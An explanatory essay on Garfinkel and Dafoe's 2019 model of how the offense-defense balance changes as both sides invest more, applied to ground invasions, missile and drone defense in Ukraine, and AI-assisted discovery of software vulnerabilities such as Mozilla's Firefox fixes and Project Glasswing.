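# How the offense-defense balance scales with investment: Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 article

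## The question and how the balance is measured

In the study of international security, the offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Political scientists have used the concept, especially since the late 1970s, to explain why some periods see more war and arms racing than others. Most have treated the balance as a property of an era and its technology. Machine guns and barbed wire, for instance, favored the defender in the First World War. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked whether the balance also depends on how much the two sides invest. If two neighboring countries both double their armies, for example, does it become easier or harder for each to invade the other? The same question arises for spending on cyberattacks and cybersecurity, on missiles and missile defenses, or on biological weapons and biosecurity.

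Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe were at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, when their article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on emerging technologies and "strategic stability". The political scientist Grauer (2020) explains in *Article Review 137* that the issue's editors used the term broadly, to mean the absence of incentives to race for arms in peacetime, to strike first in a crisis, and to escalate once a war has begun. The editors also doubted the common view that new weapons technology is bound to strengthen these incentives. Garfinkel and Dafoe's answer was mixed, since growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later in simple models of ground invasion and of the search for software flaws. They thought this might matter for artificial intelligence because many of its uses scale up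 existing capabilities.

### Why the balance matters, and the trouble with defining it

The classic argument comes from Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as foundational. It concerns the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. How bad the dilemma gets depends on the offense-defense balance. If defending is much easier than attacking, a state can strengthen its army without greatly endangering its neighbors, and states that only want to keep what they have can all be fairly secure at once. If attacking is easier, every army is a threat, and even a peaceful state has reason to attack first.

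Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, extended this into a list of ten ways easy conquest makes war more likely, including opportunistic expansion, faster arms races, greater secrecy and less willingness to negotiate. One example in the article shows why the balance matters even when nobody's intentions change. A surprise attack turns a 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. This decides the war if an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces to conquer, but achieves little if the attacker needs three times as many.

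Some scholars dispute that easy attack is dangerous. James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders should be more careful when conquest is easy, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepted the logic but found very few policymakers in history who had reasoned that way. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argued from a formal model that states are worst off at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where they must arm heavily to deter attack and the wars that do occur are large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely but also shorter and less destructive. Garfinkel and Dafoe took no side in this dispute. Their result concerns who gains when both sides invest more, so predicting war or peace from it requires a further theory.

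A more basic complaint is that the balance is too vague to study. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, found four different definitions in use. Some scholars counted only technology and took the balance to have a single value for the whole world at any one time. Van Evera added military doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments, alliances and more, which led the critic Richard Betts to call this a "gross megavariable". Others held that the balance exists only between a particular pair of states, but disagreed about whether to include military skill. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, had already tried to answer the complaints that the concept has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it, but the argument continued. Lynn-Jones advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance,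 and two decades later Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether a meaningful balance exists.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's solution is close to Lynn-Jones's advice. They speak of *an* offense-defense balance, defined relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. France and England have one balance for seizing territory on land and may have a quite different one for stealing secrets over the internet. The set of actors can be a single pair like this one or a whole system, such as nineteenth-century Europe, in which case the balance describes a typical pair within it. Under this definition, most statements about how "the" balance has shifted over the centuries are about European states trying to capture territory.

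This deals with the first half of the complaint but does much less for the second. To know the balance in a real conflict, one would still have to know how investments affect outcomes in that conflict, and the article gives no method for finding out. Its notation is precise enough, however, for readers to assume an answer and work out what follows.

### Contest success functions and the two measures

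The notation starts from three quantities. A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is how successful the attack turns out to be. A contest success function, a tool that Garfinkel and Dafoe adapted from the economics of conflict, gives the success that the attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

The E stands for expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Economists usually let S take only two values, victory or defeat, but Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow degrees of success. In an invasion, S could be the area captured, the economic value of that area, or simply whether the invasion succeeds. Technology, terrain and doctrine, which were on Van Evera's list, determine the shape of F and are not separate inputs.

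Investment also needs a unit. It can be measured in resources, such as dollars, or in capabilities, such as tanks, troops, or Armored Division Equivalents, which adjust the size of a force for its quality. It can also be measured in utility lost, meaning how much the investor gives up of everything else it values. Garfinkel and Dafoe think utility is often the most relevant quantity for strategy but is hard to measure. Dollars are easier to measure but may need further assumptions to be informative. The choice of unit affects how the balance appears to change as investment grows. If the second thousand tanks cost more than the first, doubling the budget less than doubles the number of tanks, so a result about tanks does not carry over directly to budgets. The article's two main models use capabilities, namely the size of ground forces and the effort spent looking for software flaws.

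F depends only on the two investment amounts, so it leaves out who moves first. Jervis had included this in the ease of attack, which for him covered both what a dollar of offense achieves against a dollar of defense and whether a side with forces already in hand does better by striking first. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe followed them. As a result, the article offers little insight into crises, where the temptation to move first causes the most harm.

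F describes the whole contest. An offense-defense balance is a partial summary of it, and the article defines two such summaries. The first is the ratio-for-success. Fix a level of success S*, find the smallest attacking investment that reaches it, and divide the defender's investment by that amount:

ratio-for-success = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The higher the ratio of the defender's spending to what the attacker must spend to succeed, the easier attack is. If the defender has spent $10 million and the attacker can reach its goal with $2 million, the ratio is 5. If the attacker needs $30 million, the ratio is one third.

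The second summary is success-from-a-ratio. This time one fixes the ratio of the two investments and asks how well the attacker does. If the defender's investment is R* times the attacker's, the attacker has D/R* to spend, and so:

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D)

With R* set to 1 the two sides invest equally, and the formula gives the attacker's expected success in an even contest.

Earlier versions of both measures appear in Van Evera's article, which proposed gauging the balance by either an aggressor's chance of conquering a target with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. The two measures are closely related because, as long as extra investment by the attacker smoothly improves its prospects, an attacker with D/R* to spend can reach S* exactly when the ratio-for-success is at least R*. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect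 the two to move together in most cases, and often analyze only one.

### What changes when both sides grow

The older definitions made it hard to ask the opening question about doubled armies. Lynn-Jones wrote in 1995 that if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if the balance simply *is* the ratio 3:1, then $6 million must be just enough against $2 million, and $3 billion against $1 billion. The definition therefore rules out any effect of scale. Glaser and Kaufmann avoided this, perhaps unintentionally, by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender *has deployed*. Their ratio can differ from one level of deployment to the next, which in effect makes the balance a function of D rather than a constant, though they did not draw attention to this.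 Under both definitions, an attack either succeeds or fails, and the investments determine which. That suits a decisive battle better than a campaign of cyberattacks on a power grid, where damage comes in degrees and luck plays a part.

In 2001, Lynn-Jones came close to the question of scale in a thought experiment about measuring the balance. Each year the US Army would stage a mock battle at its training center in the California desert. The defending commander would get a fixed budget and the attacking commander a growing one, until the attacker won, say, 70 or 90 percent of the time. This would give the inverse of the ratio-for-success at a single value of D. In a footnote, Lynn-Jones adds that one could repeat the exercise with brigades and divisions to see whether the balance varied with the size of the force, and then average the results, although averaging would remove the variation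 that interested Garfinkel and Dafoe.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use "scaling" to mean how either measure changes as the defender's investment D increases. Scaling is offensive if the measure rises with D, which means growth favors the attacker, and defensive if the measure falls, which means growth favors the defender. If the measure rises while investment is low enough and falls once investment is high enough, they call the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

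In some contests, the offense-defense balance does not change as investment grows. Suppose, in an example that is not from the article, that the attacker's chance of victory is A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. An attacker with $3 million against $1 million wins 75 percent of the time, and so does an attacker with $6 million against $2 million. The ratio-for-success for a 75 percent chance is one third whatever the defender spends. Lynn-Jones's definition would be adequate here, and two neighbors who doubled their armies would spend more without changing the odds of a successful attack.

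The article's example is a defender who builds a wall along its border. An attacker can go around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much as half of one. To use made-up figures, suppose the border is 100 kilometers long and each kilometer of wall costs $1 million. A defender with $50 million leaves half the border open, and the attacker can get through the gap with a $5 million force, so the ratio-for-success is 10. A defender with $100 million can complete the wall. If breaching it takes a $200 million force, the ratio drops to 0.5. Success-from-a-ratio also shifts toward the defender when the two budgets are equal. The attacker gets in if each side spends $50 million but not if each spends $100 million, even though the technology is the same.

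The choice of how to measure success can also affect the answer. Suppose S is the number of soldiers who get past a defensive line, and doubling both armies doubles S. By the article's definition, this is offensive scaling, even though the same share of the attacking army gets through. Whether the defender is worse off depends on whether the threat comes from the number of soldiers who get through or their share of the attacking army, and whoever chooses S has to make that judgment.

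Garfinkel and Dafoe give the German invasion of France in 1940 as a historical counterpart to the wall. France had fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but had not extended the line along the Belgian border, and the German plan took advantage of the gap. Citing Robert Jackson's history of the campaign, they report that cost was a significant factor in the French decision. They conclude that the war would plausibly have gone notably better for the defense if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that cost was the main constraint. If France left the Belgian border open mainly for diplomatic or military reasons, it might have spent the extra money on something else. Germany would also have had twice the forces to attack any remaining weak points.

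## Ground invasions, missiles and drones

In the border wall example, the attacker goes through a gap that the defender lacked the resources to close. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a ground invasion by replacing the wall with troops. They ask how the size of the force that gets through the defender's line changes as both armies grow.

### The invasion model

Military writers had long tried to work out how many troops a border needs. In the best-known answer, from 1960, the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a minimum ratio of troops to space to keep a front continuous. An attacker would need more than three times the defender's strength to break a continuous front, but if the defender fell below the minimum ratio, even a modest attack could succeed.

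Garfinkel and Dafoe start with a similar model, in which the front has N points where the attacker might strike. At most M troops can usefully fight at any one point, because a denser force has less room to move, endangers its own members and is an easier target for artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker must outnumber them by more than B to 1 at a point to break through there. By a longstanding rule of thumb, B is 3.

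In this simplified model, the defender places its army at the border. To break through at a point, the attacker must destroy every defender there, and each side's losses are proportional to the initial size of the other's force. All points along the border are alike, and no reinforcements arrive during a battle. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, and both sides distribute their troops as well as they can given that fact.

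Under these assumptions, the defender spreads its troops evenly, with D/N at each point, and the attacker puts the full M at as many points as its army allows. Garfinkel and Dafoe report a proof in their appendix that this is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side could do better by changing its own deployment alone. The expected size of the force that gets through is then:

E[S] = Σ (i = 1 to N) max{0, max{0, min{M, A − M(i − 1)}} − B · min{M, D/N}}

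The formula adds up a result for each point of the front. At each point, it takes the number of attackers (M at the first point, M at the second, and so on until no attackers are left) and subtracts B times the number of defenders. If the result is negative, no attackers get through at that point.

The article's graphs use a front with 10 points, a required ratio of 2 to 1, and units of force chosen so that M is 1. With equal armies, the formula gives these results:

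| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force through at each attacked point | Total force through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker can strike at more points, but the defender makes each point harder to break. The total force that gets through is the number of points attacked times the force that gets through at each. For equal armies of x units, where x is a whole number up to 5, that total is x(1 − 0.2x). While the defensive line is thin, the attacker gains more from an extra point of attack than it loses to the thicker line. As the armies keep growing, the loss becomes larger than the gain. Once the defender has 5 units, no attacking army gets through, however large, because only 1 unit can fight at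 each point and it needs to outnumber the defenders there by more than 2 to 1.

The ratio-for-success changes in a similar way. The attacker needs 1.4 units to get 1 unit through against a defending force of 1, 1.8 against 2, 2.8 against 3, and 5 against 4. The ratio rises from about 0.7 to 1.1, stays near 1.1, and then drops to 0.8.

The attacker gains from early growth in both armies only if the measure is the number of troops that get through. The share of the attacking army that gets through falls from the start, from 80 percent when each side has 1 unit to 20 percent when each has 4. Garfinkel and Dafoe chose the number because an attacker with more troops across the line can usually capture more territory and do more damage to the remaining defenders from the flanks and rear. This seems right for conquering a country, since the country's size doesn't depend on the size of the armies.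 If the attacker cared mainly about its own losses, growth would favor the defender throughout.

A far more detailed model had already produced a similar curve. In *Defense at Low Force Levels*, Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991) studied how far NATO could cut its forces in Europe as the Cold War ended. In their theory, the attacker masses at one place and the defender rushes reserves there. Terrain limits the size of the first assault wave, so when both armies grow, the defender's line gets thicker but the wave does not get larger. With equal forces on an 850-kilometer front, the attacker gains more territory as each side grows to roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tanks or equivalent vehicles, then less as they grow further. By this count, NATO would have had about 37,000 on its central front after the cuts then under negotiation, well above that range.

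Biddle and colleagues nonetheless rejected Liddell Hart's fixed minimum. In their model, a defender with thin forces does best to hold more of them in reserve, defend in greater depth and rely more on counterattacks. The attacker then gains only moderately from lower force levels, but if the defender keeps the shallow deployment that suits a large army, the defense effectively collapses below about 40,000 vehicles. The defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is closer to this second case, since it puts everyone in the line and keeps no reserves, so the model probably exaggerates how much a thin defense helps the attacker. Biddle and colleagues tested their hypotheses in a combat simulation, so the agreement between the two models is not evidence from real wars.

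### The Normandy landings

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Allied invasion of France in 1944 as a historical illustration. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread their troops among many plausible sites. As a result, the Allies greatly outnumbered the defenders on the five beaches they chose. They still struggled, and suffered several times more casualties than the defenders, because landing from the sea is so difficult. They also seem to have been close to the maximum useful concentration of troops, with congestion on Sword Beach in particular.

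Garfinkel and Dafoe then imagine the same landings at other scales. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more comfortably. With much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their objectives.

The history supports the model's assumptions better than its prediction. Surprise, the defender's local advantage and the limit on concentration were all present in Normandy. But the larger and smaller landings are hypothetical, and claims about how they would have gone rely on the same reasoning as the model. Those claims also assume that other important factors, such as Allied control of the air and sea, would have stayed the same. A proper test would compare many invasions with similar force ratios but different numbers of troops per kilometer.

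### The general model and its four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe conflict more abstractly to find out where else to expect OD-scaling. The defender has an attack surface of separate attack vectors, which in an invasion are the points along the front. Each side invests to cover these vectors, up to some maximum for each. An investment function describes how a side's total investment is distributed across the vectors, such as the defender's even spread of troops. A local contest success function gives the attacker's success at each vector, based on both sides' coverage there. An aggregation function combines these local results into the overall outcome, which in an invasion is the total number of troops that get through.

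Four properties are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Local defense superiority: if the defender has maximum coverage of a vector, the attacker's success there is approximately zero.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender has maximum coverage of every vector.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have appreciable success at one or more vectors, because it covers them much more heavily than the defender does.
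- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves approximately nothing if it achieves approximately nothing at every vector, and something appreciable if it does so at even one.

If both sides increase their investments from zero at a fixed ratio, the attacker's overall success first rises and then falls. An attacker who invests nothing achieves nothing. At some higher level of investment there is a gap to exploit, and success at that one attack vector is enough for appreciable success overall. Eventually the defender covers every vector, the attacker fails at all of them, and overall success returns to about zero. The same argument applies to the article's model of the search for software flaws, where each flaw is a vector and a side covers it by finding it.

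The four properties are sufficient for the pattern but not necessary, so a conflict that lacks one might still show it. They also don't show how much investment it takes to reach the peak, and two real opponents might never spend enough to get past it. The rise and fall may not be smooth either. In the invasion example, 1.2 units get through when each army has 2 or 3 units, but only 1.0 gets through when each has 2.5, because the attacker's leftover half unit is just too small to break through at a third point.

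The model also has only a single round, in which both sides commit everything, so it cannot represent reinforcements, successive waves of attackers or repeated missile salvos. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but acknowledge that they had not explored this in depth. Adding rounds could matter a great deal for invasions. In the case where each side has 5 units and nobody gets through, an attacking unit meets half a unit of defenders, and under the model's rule for losses the two forces destroy each other. A second attacking unit sent to the same point would meet no resistance unless the defender had already moved more troops there, so the outcome would depend on how fast each side could bring up troops.

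Biddle and colleagues' theory centers on that race, and the attacker's gains still rise and then fall in their model, which gives the guess some support. Garfinkel and Dafoe also report that the basic mechanism still held when they allowed for reinforcements and a more realistic law of attrition in their appendix. They offer no such check for several rounds of missile attacks.

### Missile defense

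Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defense to lack one of the four properties. They consider a warship that relies on surface-to-air missiles to shoot down incoming ones. The attack vectors are the paths by which a missile can reach the ship, and an intercepted missile does no harm. The attacker has opportunities because some interceptors miss.

They take a formula from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker launches A missiles, and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

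E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

The exponent D/A is the number of interceptors per missile, assumed to be a whole number, and (1 − P)^(D/A) is the chance that all the interceptors fired at a missile miss. If every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), interceptors work 80 percent of the time (P = 0.8), and the ship fires one at each missile, then 10 missiles produce 2 hits on average and 100 produce 20. With the same P and Q, the attacker needs 10 missiles to average 2 hits against 10 interceptors, but only 50 against 100 interceptors, so the ratio-for-success rises from 1 to 2.

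The article's formula for success-from-a-ratio appears to contain an error. If the defender has R* interceptors for each missile, the attacker launches D/R* missiles and the expected number of hits is Q · (D/R*) · (1 − P)^R*. The printed version, Q · D · (1 − P)^R*, omits the division by R*. The two agree when R* is 1, and in both the number of hits grows in proportion to D, so the difference does not affect the conclusion.

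Growth therefore favors the attacker at every scale, unless the defender can saturate the surface around the ship with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with unlimited interceptors, because they would interfere with and destroy one another. In practice a ship can also store and launch only a limited number. The share of the attacker's missiles that get through stays at 20 percent, but the number that get through rises, and a few hits would sink the ship.

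The result also assumes a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles. If the defender can afford three interceptors for each of 100 missiles, the expected number of hits falls from 20 to 0.8.

### Drone swarms and the evidence from Ukraine

Attacks by swarms of armed drones were still speculative in 2019. The only military swarms known to be in development, such as the US Perdix, were not designed to carry munitions. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagined a target protected mainly by its own swarm. This resembles missile defense, except that drones can coordinate closely, hover in place and take on several attackers one after another. A defender might therefore be able to fill the airspace around a target with drones even if it could not do so with missiles. They considered OD-scaling plausible here but far from certain, and noted that their analysis would matter less if defenders relied more on guns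 or area denial weapons.

The war in Ukraine has since produced data on attacks with very large numbers of drones, though not on coordinated swarms of this kind. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones mixed with decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, tracks these attacks using reports from the Ukrainian Air Force. Ukraine intercepted 87 percent of the drones in September 2025 but 81 percent in December, when 987 of the 5,131 drones Russia launched were not intercepted. In May 2026 Russia launched 7,717 drones and missiles, and the foundation found that Ukraine's interception rate had improved.

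The defense was growing too, largely through small drones that intercept other drones. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports that the country made 100,000 of these in a year and expanded production capacity eightfold in 2026. In *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, the state news agency Ukrinform reports Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled even as Russian launches increased by 35 percent monthly. Despite the headline, his claim covers only interceptor drones, not the overall interception rate. The figure of 33,000 in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) covers drones of various types, so it is not comparable with the monthly counts of long-range drones.

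The interception rate fell and then rose, which looks a little like OD-scaling, but the figures cannot establish it because they do not show whether the two sides' investments grew in proportion. Both sides were also changing their technology as well as the number of weapons they used. In November 2025, for example, Ukraine began serial production of a new interceptor called Octopus, while Russia had modified some Shaheds to fire air-to-air missiles at Ukrainian aircraft, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reported. The number of drones that get through is an imperfect measure of the attacker's success, since 38 percent of the drones in December were decoys. Most of the figures also come from the Ukrainian government, which has an interest in how its defenses appear.

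Cheaper interceptors could explain the improvement without any scaling effect. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that an interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000 and a Shahed upwards of $100,000, and cites President Zelenskyy for an average success rate of 68 percent. If each interceptor's chance of success were independent, sending three at each drone would stop about 97 percent of drones, for at most $15,000 per drone. Buying more interceptors raises D/A, the number of interceptors per attacker in the missile formula. This helps the defender at any scale, as long as the interceptors can reach the drones.

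Comparing raids of different sizes comes closer to a test. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts the hit rate as low as 5 percent in some raids that were especially large or went deep into Ukraine, compared with 40 to 50 percent in raids of 100 to 200 drones. If large raids were overwhelming the defenses, one would expect them to have higher hit rates. But drones on deep raids spend longer over defended territory, and the comparison does not hold the ratio of interceptors to drones fixed.

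Ukraine also has far more to protect than the single target in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example. Russia can choose among cities, power stations and factories across the country, much as the invader in their ground model chooses among points on a front. Ukraine might saturate the air over one power station with defenses long before it could do so everywhere, and this would not be visible in national monthly totals.

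## Software vulnerabilities and the record of AI bug finding

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second main model replaces points along a border with flaws in a piece of software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an outsider can use to do something the owner doesn't want, such as stealing files or shutting down a machine. Security specialists call it a zero-day if the developers and users don't know about it and so can't fix it. Many governments and criminal groups are thought to stockpile zero-days. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which Garfinkel and Dafoe describe as American and Israeli, used four zero-days, all in Windows.

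### The model

The attacker is anyone trying to acquire zero-days for a particular system, and the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing that system, taken together. Both sides search for flaws, and the attacker's success is the number it finds that the defender does not. The model assumes that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds, and that no new flaws appear during the search. It also assumes that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the system has N flaws, then:

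E[S] = min{N, A} · (N − min{N, D}) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Since the two searches are independent, the defender will on average have missed that same share of the flaws the attacker finds.

Suppose a system has 10 flaws and both sides invest equally in finding them. With 1 unit of effort each, the attacker finds one flaw, and there is a 90 percent chance that the defender missed it, so the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. With 5 units each, the attacker finds five flaws and can expect the defender to have missed half of them, which gives 2.5 zero-days. The expected number falls back to 0.9 with 9 units each and to zero with 10. The ratio-for-success, which is the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, also rises and then falls. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs about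 1.1 units against a defender's 1, 2 against 5, and 10 against 9, so the ratio goes from 0.9 to 2.5 and back to 0.9.

The balance turns toward defense once each side has found half the flaws, but the system may still be far from safe. If it has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 90 percent of them, the attacker can still expect to have 90 zero-days. The decline in zero-days also matters less to an attacker who needs only one. In the system with 10 flaws, if each side has found nine, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of holding the one the defender missed, which is the same chance of having a zero-day as when each side had found only one flaw.

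### Rescorla's argument and the forecast for automated discovery

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether defenders should look for flaws at all. He argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover any given flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it barely hinders them. If he was right, growth in bug hunting on both sides would strongly favor attack. A 2017 RAND Corporation study of rediscovery, which Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the most sophisticated to date, supported his claim that rediscovery is unlikely but did not settle the question.

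The model gives the same result as long as defenders have found few of the flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 10, the attacker loses 1 percent of the flaws it finds. If both sides double their effort, the attacker loses 2 percent but finds twice as many. The two analyses differ at higher levels of effort, where rediscovery becomes normal. If the defender finds 900 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker loses 90 percent of its finds.

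Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated tools by treating better tools as more effort on both sides. In 2019 human testers were still finding flaws that such tools missed. All else being equal, improving the tools would help attackers at first and defenders past some point. But they noted that the flaws found by different highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by different human experts, and reported in their appendix that such correlation favors the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides' tools find flaws in the same order, an attacker who puts in no more effort than the defender never gets a zero-day.

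They therefore called the short-run effect ambiguous, but said the long-run effect would "decisively favor defense" if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. The forecast has no dates. Nobody knows N for a real system, so it is hard to tell which side of the peak a given program is on. By 2026, however, AI models were finding enough flaws to make it possible to check the assumptions of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

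### Whether the flaws are running out

Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude models to search the code of its Firefox browser for security bugs. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 of them in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had found.

Mozilla explained the change in terms close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The attack surface had always been finite, but it was too large to defend completely, and attackers needed only one gap. Human experts could find flaws that automated tools could not, and an attacker could spend months of expert work to find a single one. If a machine can find whatever an expert can, defenders can search the whole program cheaply. Mozilla had seen no type of flaw that humans could find and Mythos Preview could not, and an elite human researcher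 could have found each flaw the model did. Mozilla concluded in its post that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all.

The jump from 22 to 271 does not show that Firefox was close to saturation. In the model, a better tool finds more flaws until none are left, so a large number of finds could come early or late in the search. A stronger search that found very little would be better evidence of saturation.

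That had not happened by late 2026. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). This is fewer than 271, but the two searches used different models and perhaps very different amounts of effort. Some of the 81 may also have been in new code.

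Counts per release are no better a guide. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of high severity and none critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. But Braun and Kerschbaumer (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026) explain that Firefox had moved to a faster release cycle in September, which leaves less time for fixes to accumulate between versions. Mozilla had also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it found internally, instead of grouping them, which raises the count.

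Work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how much the number of flaws found can depend on the search method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a team at Arizona State University that found around 300 kernel flaws with older GPT models. The team found about 600 after organizing the search better, and about 1,000 after also training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, so the kernel evidently had far more flaws than the first search found. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up.

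The assumption of linear returns also has some support. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of 45 AI agents searched 15 open-source projects and kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. The agents could move on to fresh code, which may have hidden diminishing returns in any one place. But the assumption is not crucial. If each new flaw takes more effort to find than the last, the curve stretches out, but two equally successful and independent searchers still reach the peak when each has found half the flaws.

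The assumption that no new flaws appear is the least realistic of the three, since developers add code all the time. They can search new code with the same AI tools before release, which should reduce the number of flaws that reach users. But Mozilla warned in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the complexity of bugs could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

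### Duplicate discoveries

In 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to notice that people using AI were sending them the same bugs. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, the Linux kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated there that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

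This looks like the correlation that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would favor defenders, though there are other possible explanations. When many groups search the same well-known project, some will report the same flaw even if no two groups' findings overlap much. Duplicates also become more common as fewer undiscovered flaws remain. And the reports come from people who want the flaws fixed, so they show overlap only among defenders. They are still evidence against Rescorla's premise, because an attacker with similar tools would presumably find many of the same bugs.

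Anthropic's experiment seems at first to suggest the opposite. The 45 agents, all running Mythos Preview, shared a forum and could search anywhere in the 15 projects. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code. The coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were common to both, and Anthropic called the two methods largely complementary.

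However, the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half its finds lay outside the core code, to which the independent agents were restricted. The overlap of 12 is small next to the group's 266 finds but is more than half of the agents' 21. Ecologists estimate an animal population by trapping twice and counting how many animals turn up both times, and the same method can estimate the number of flaws. If the two searches were independent, the core code contained about 230 flaws that these methods could find (133 × 21 / 12), and the group had already found more than half of them. If it contained many more than 230, the two searches overlapped more than expected by chance. Either case is good for the defender in the model.

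This is a single experiment in which every agent ran the same AI model. An attacker with another model might find different flaws, and even the same model's findings vary from one run to the next. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more of the vulnerabilities than one run did.

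Correlation also hurts defenders, because the time between discovery and repair becomes more dangerous if attackers soon find the same flaws. One participant in the mailing-list discussion suggested treating any flaw found with an AI model as already public. Bagnall added that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so users who update late are at greater risk.

### Flaws that defenders find but do not fix

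In the article's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, showed how long it can take to fix flaws after finding them. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, an AI model it held back from the public, and also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

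That is 14 percent, but the figure comes from early in the process. By convention, developers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic thought it had missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. It also attributed the low figure partly to overloaded maintainers. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports.

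A small extension of the formula, which is not in Garfinkel and Dafoe's article, shows why this matters. Suppose that the defender fixes only a share p of the flaws it finds before attackers can use them. With equal effort x, up to N, the number of usable flaws in the attacker's hands is then:

x(1 − p · x/N)

For a system with 10 flaws, this gives:

| Effort on each side | All found flaws fixed (p = 1) | 80 percent fixed (p = 0.8) | Half fixed (p = 0.5) |
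|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.52 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

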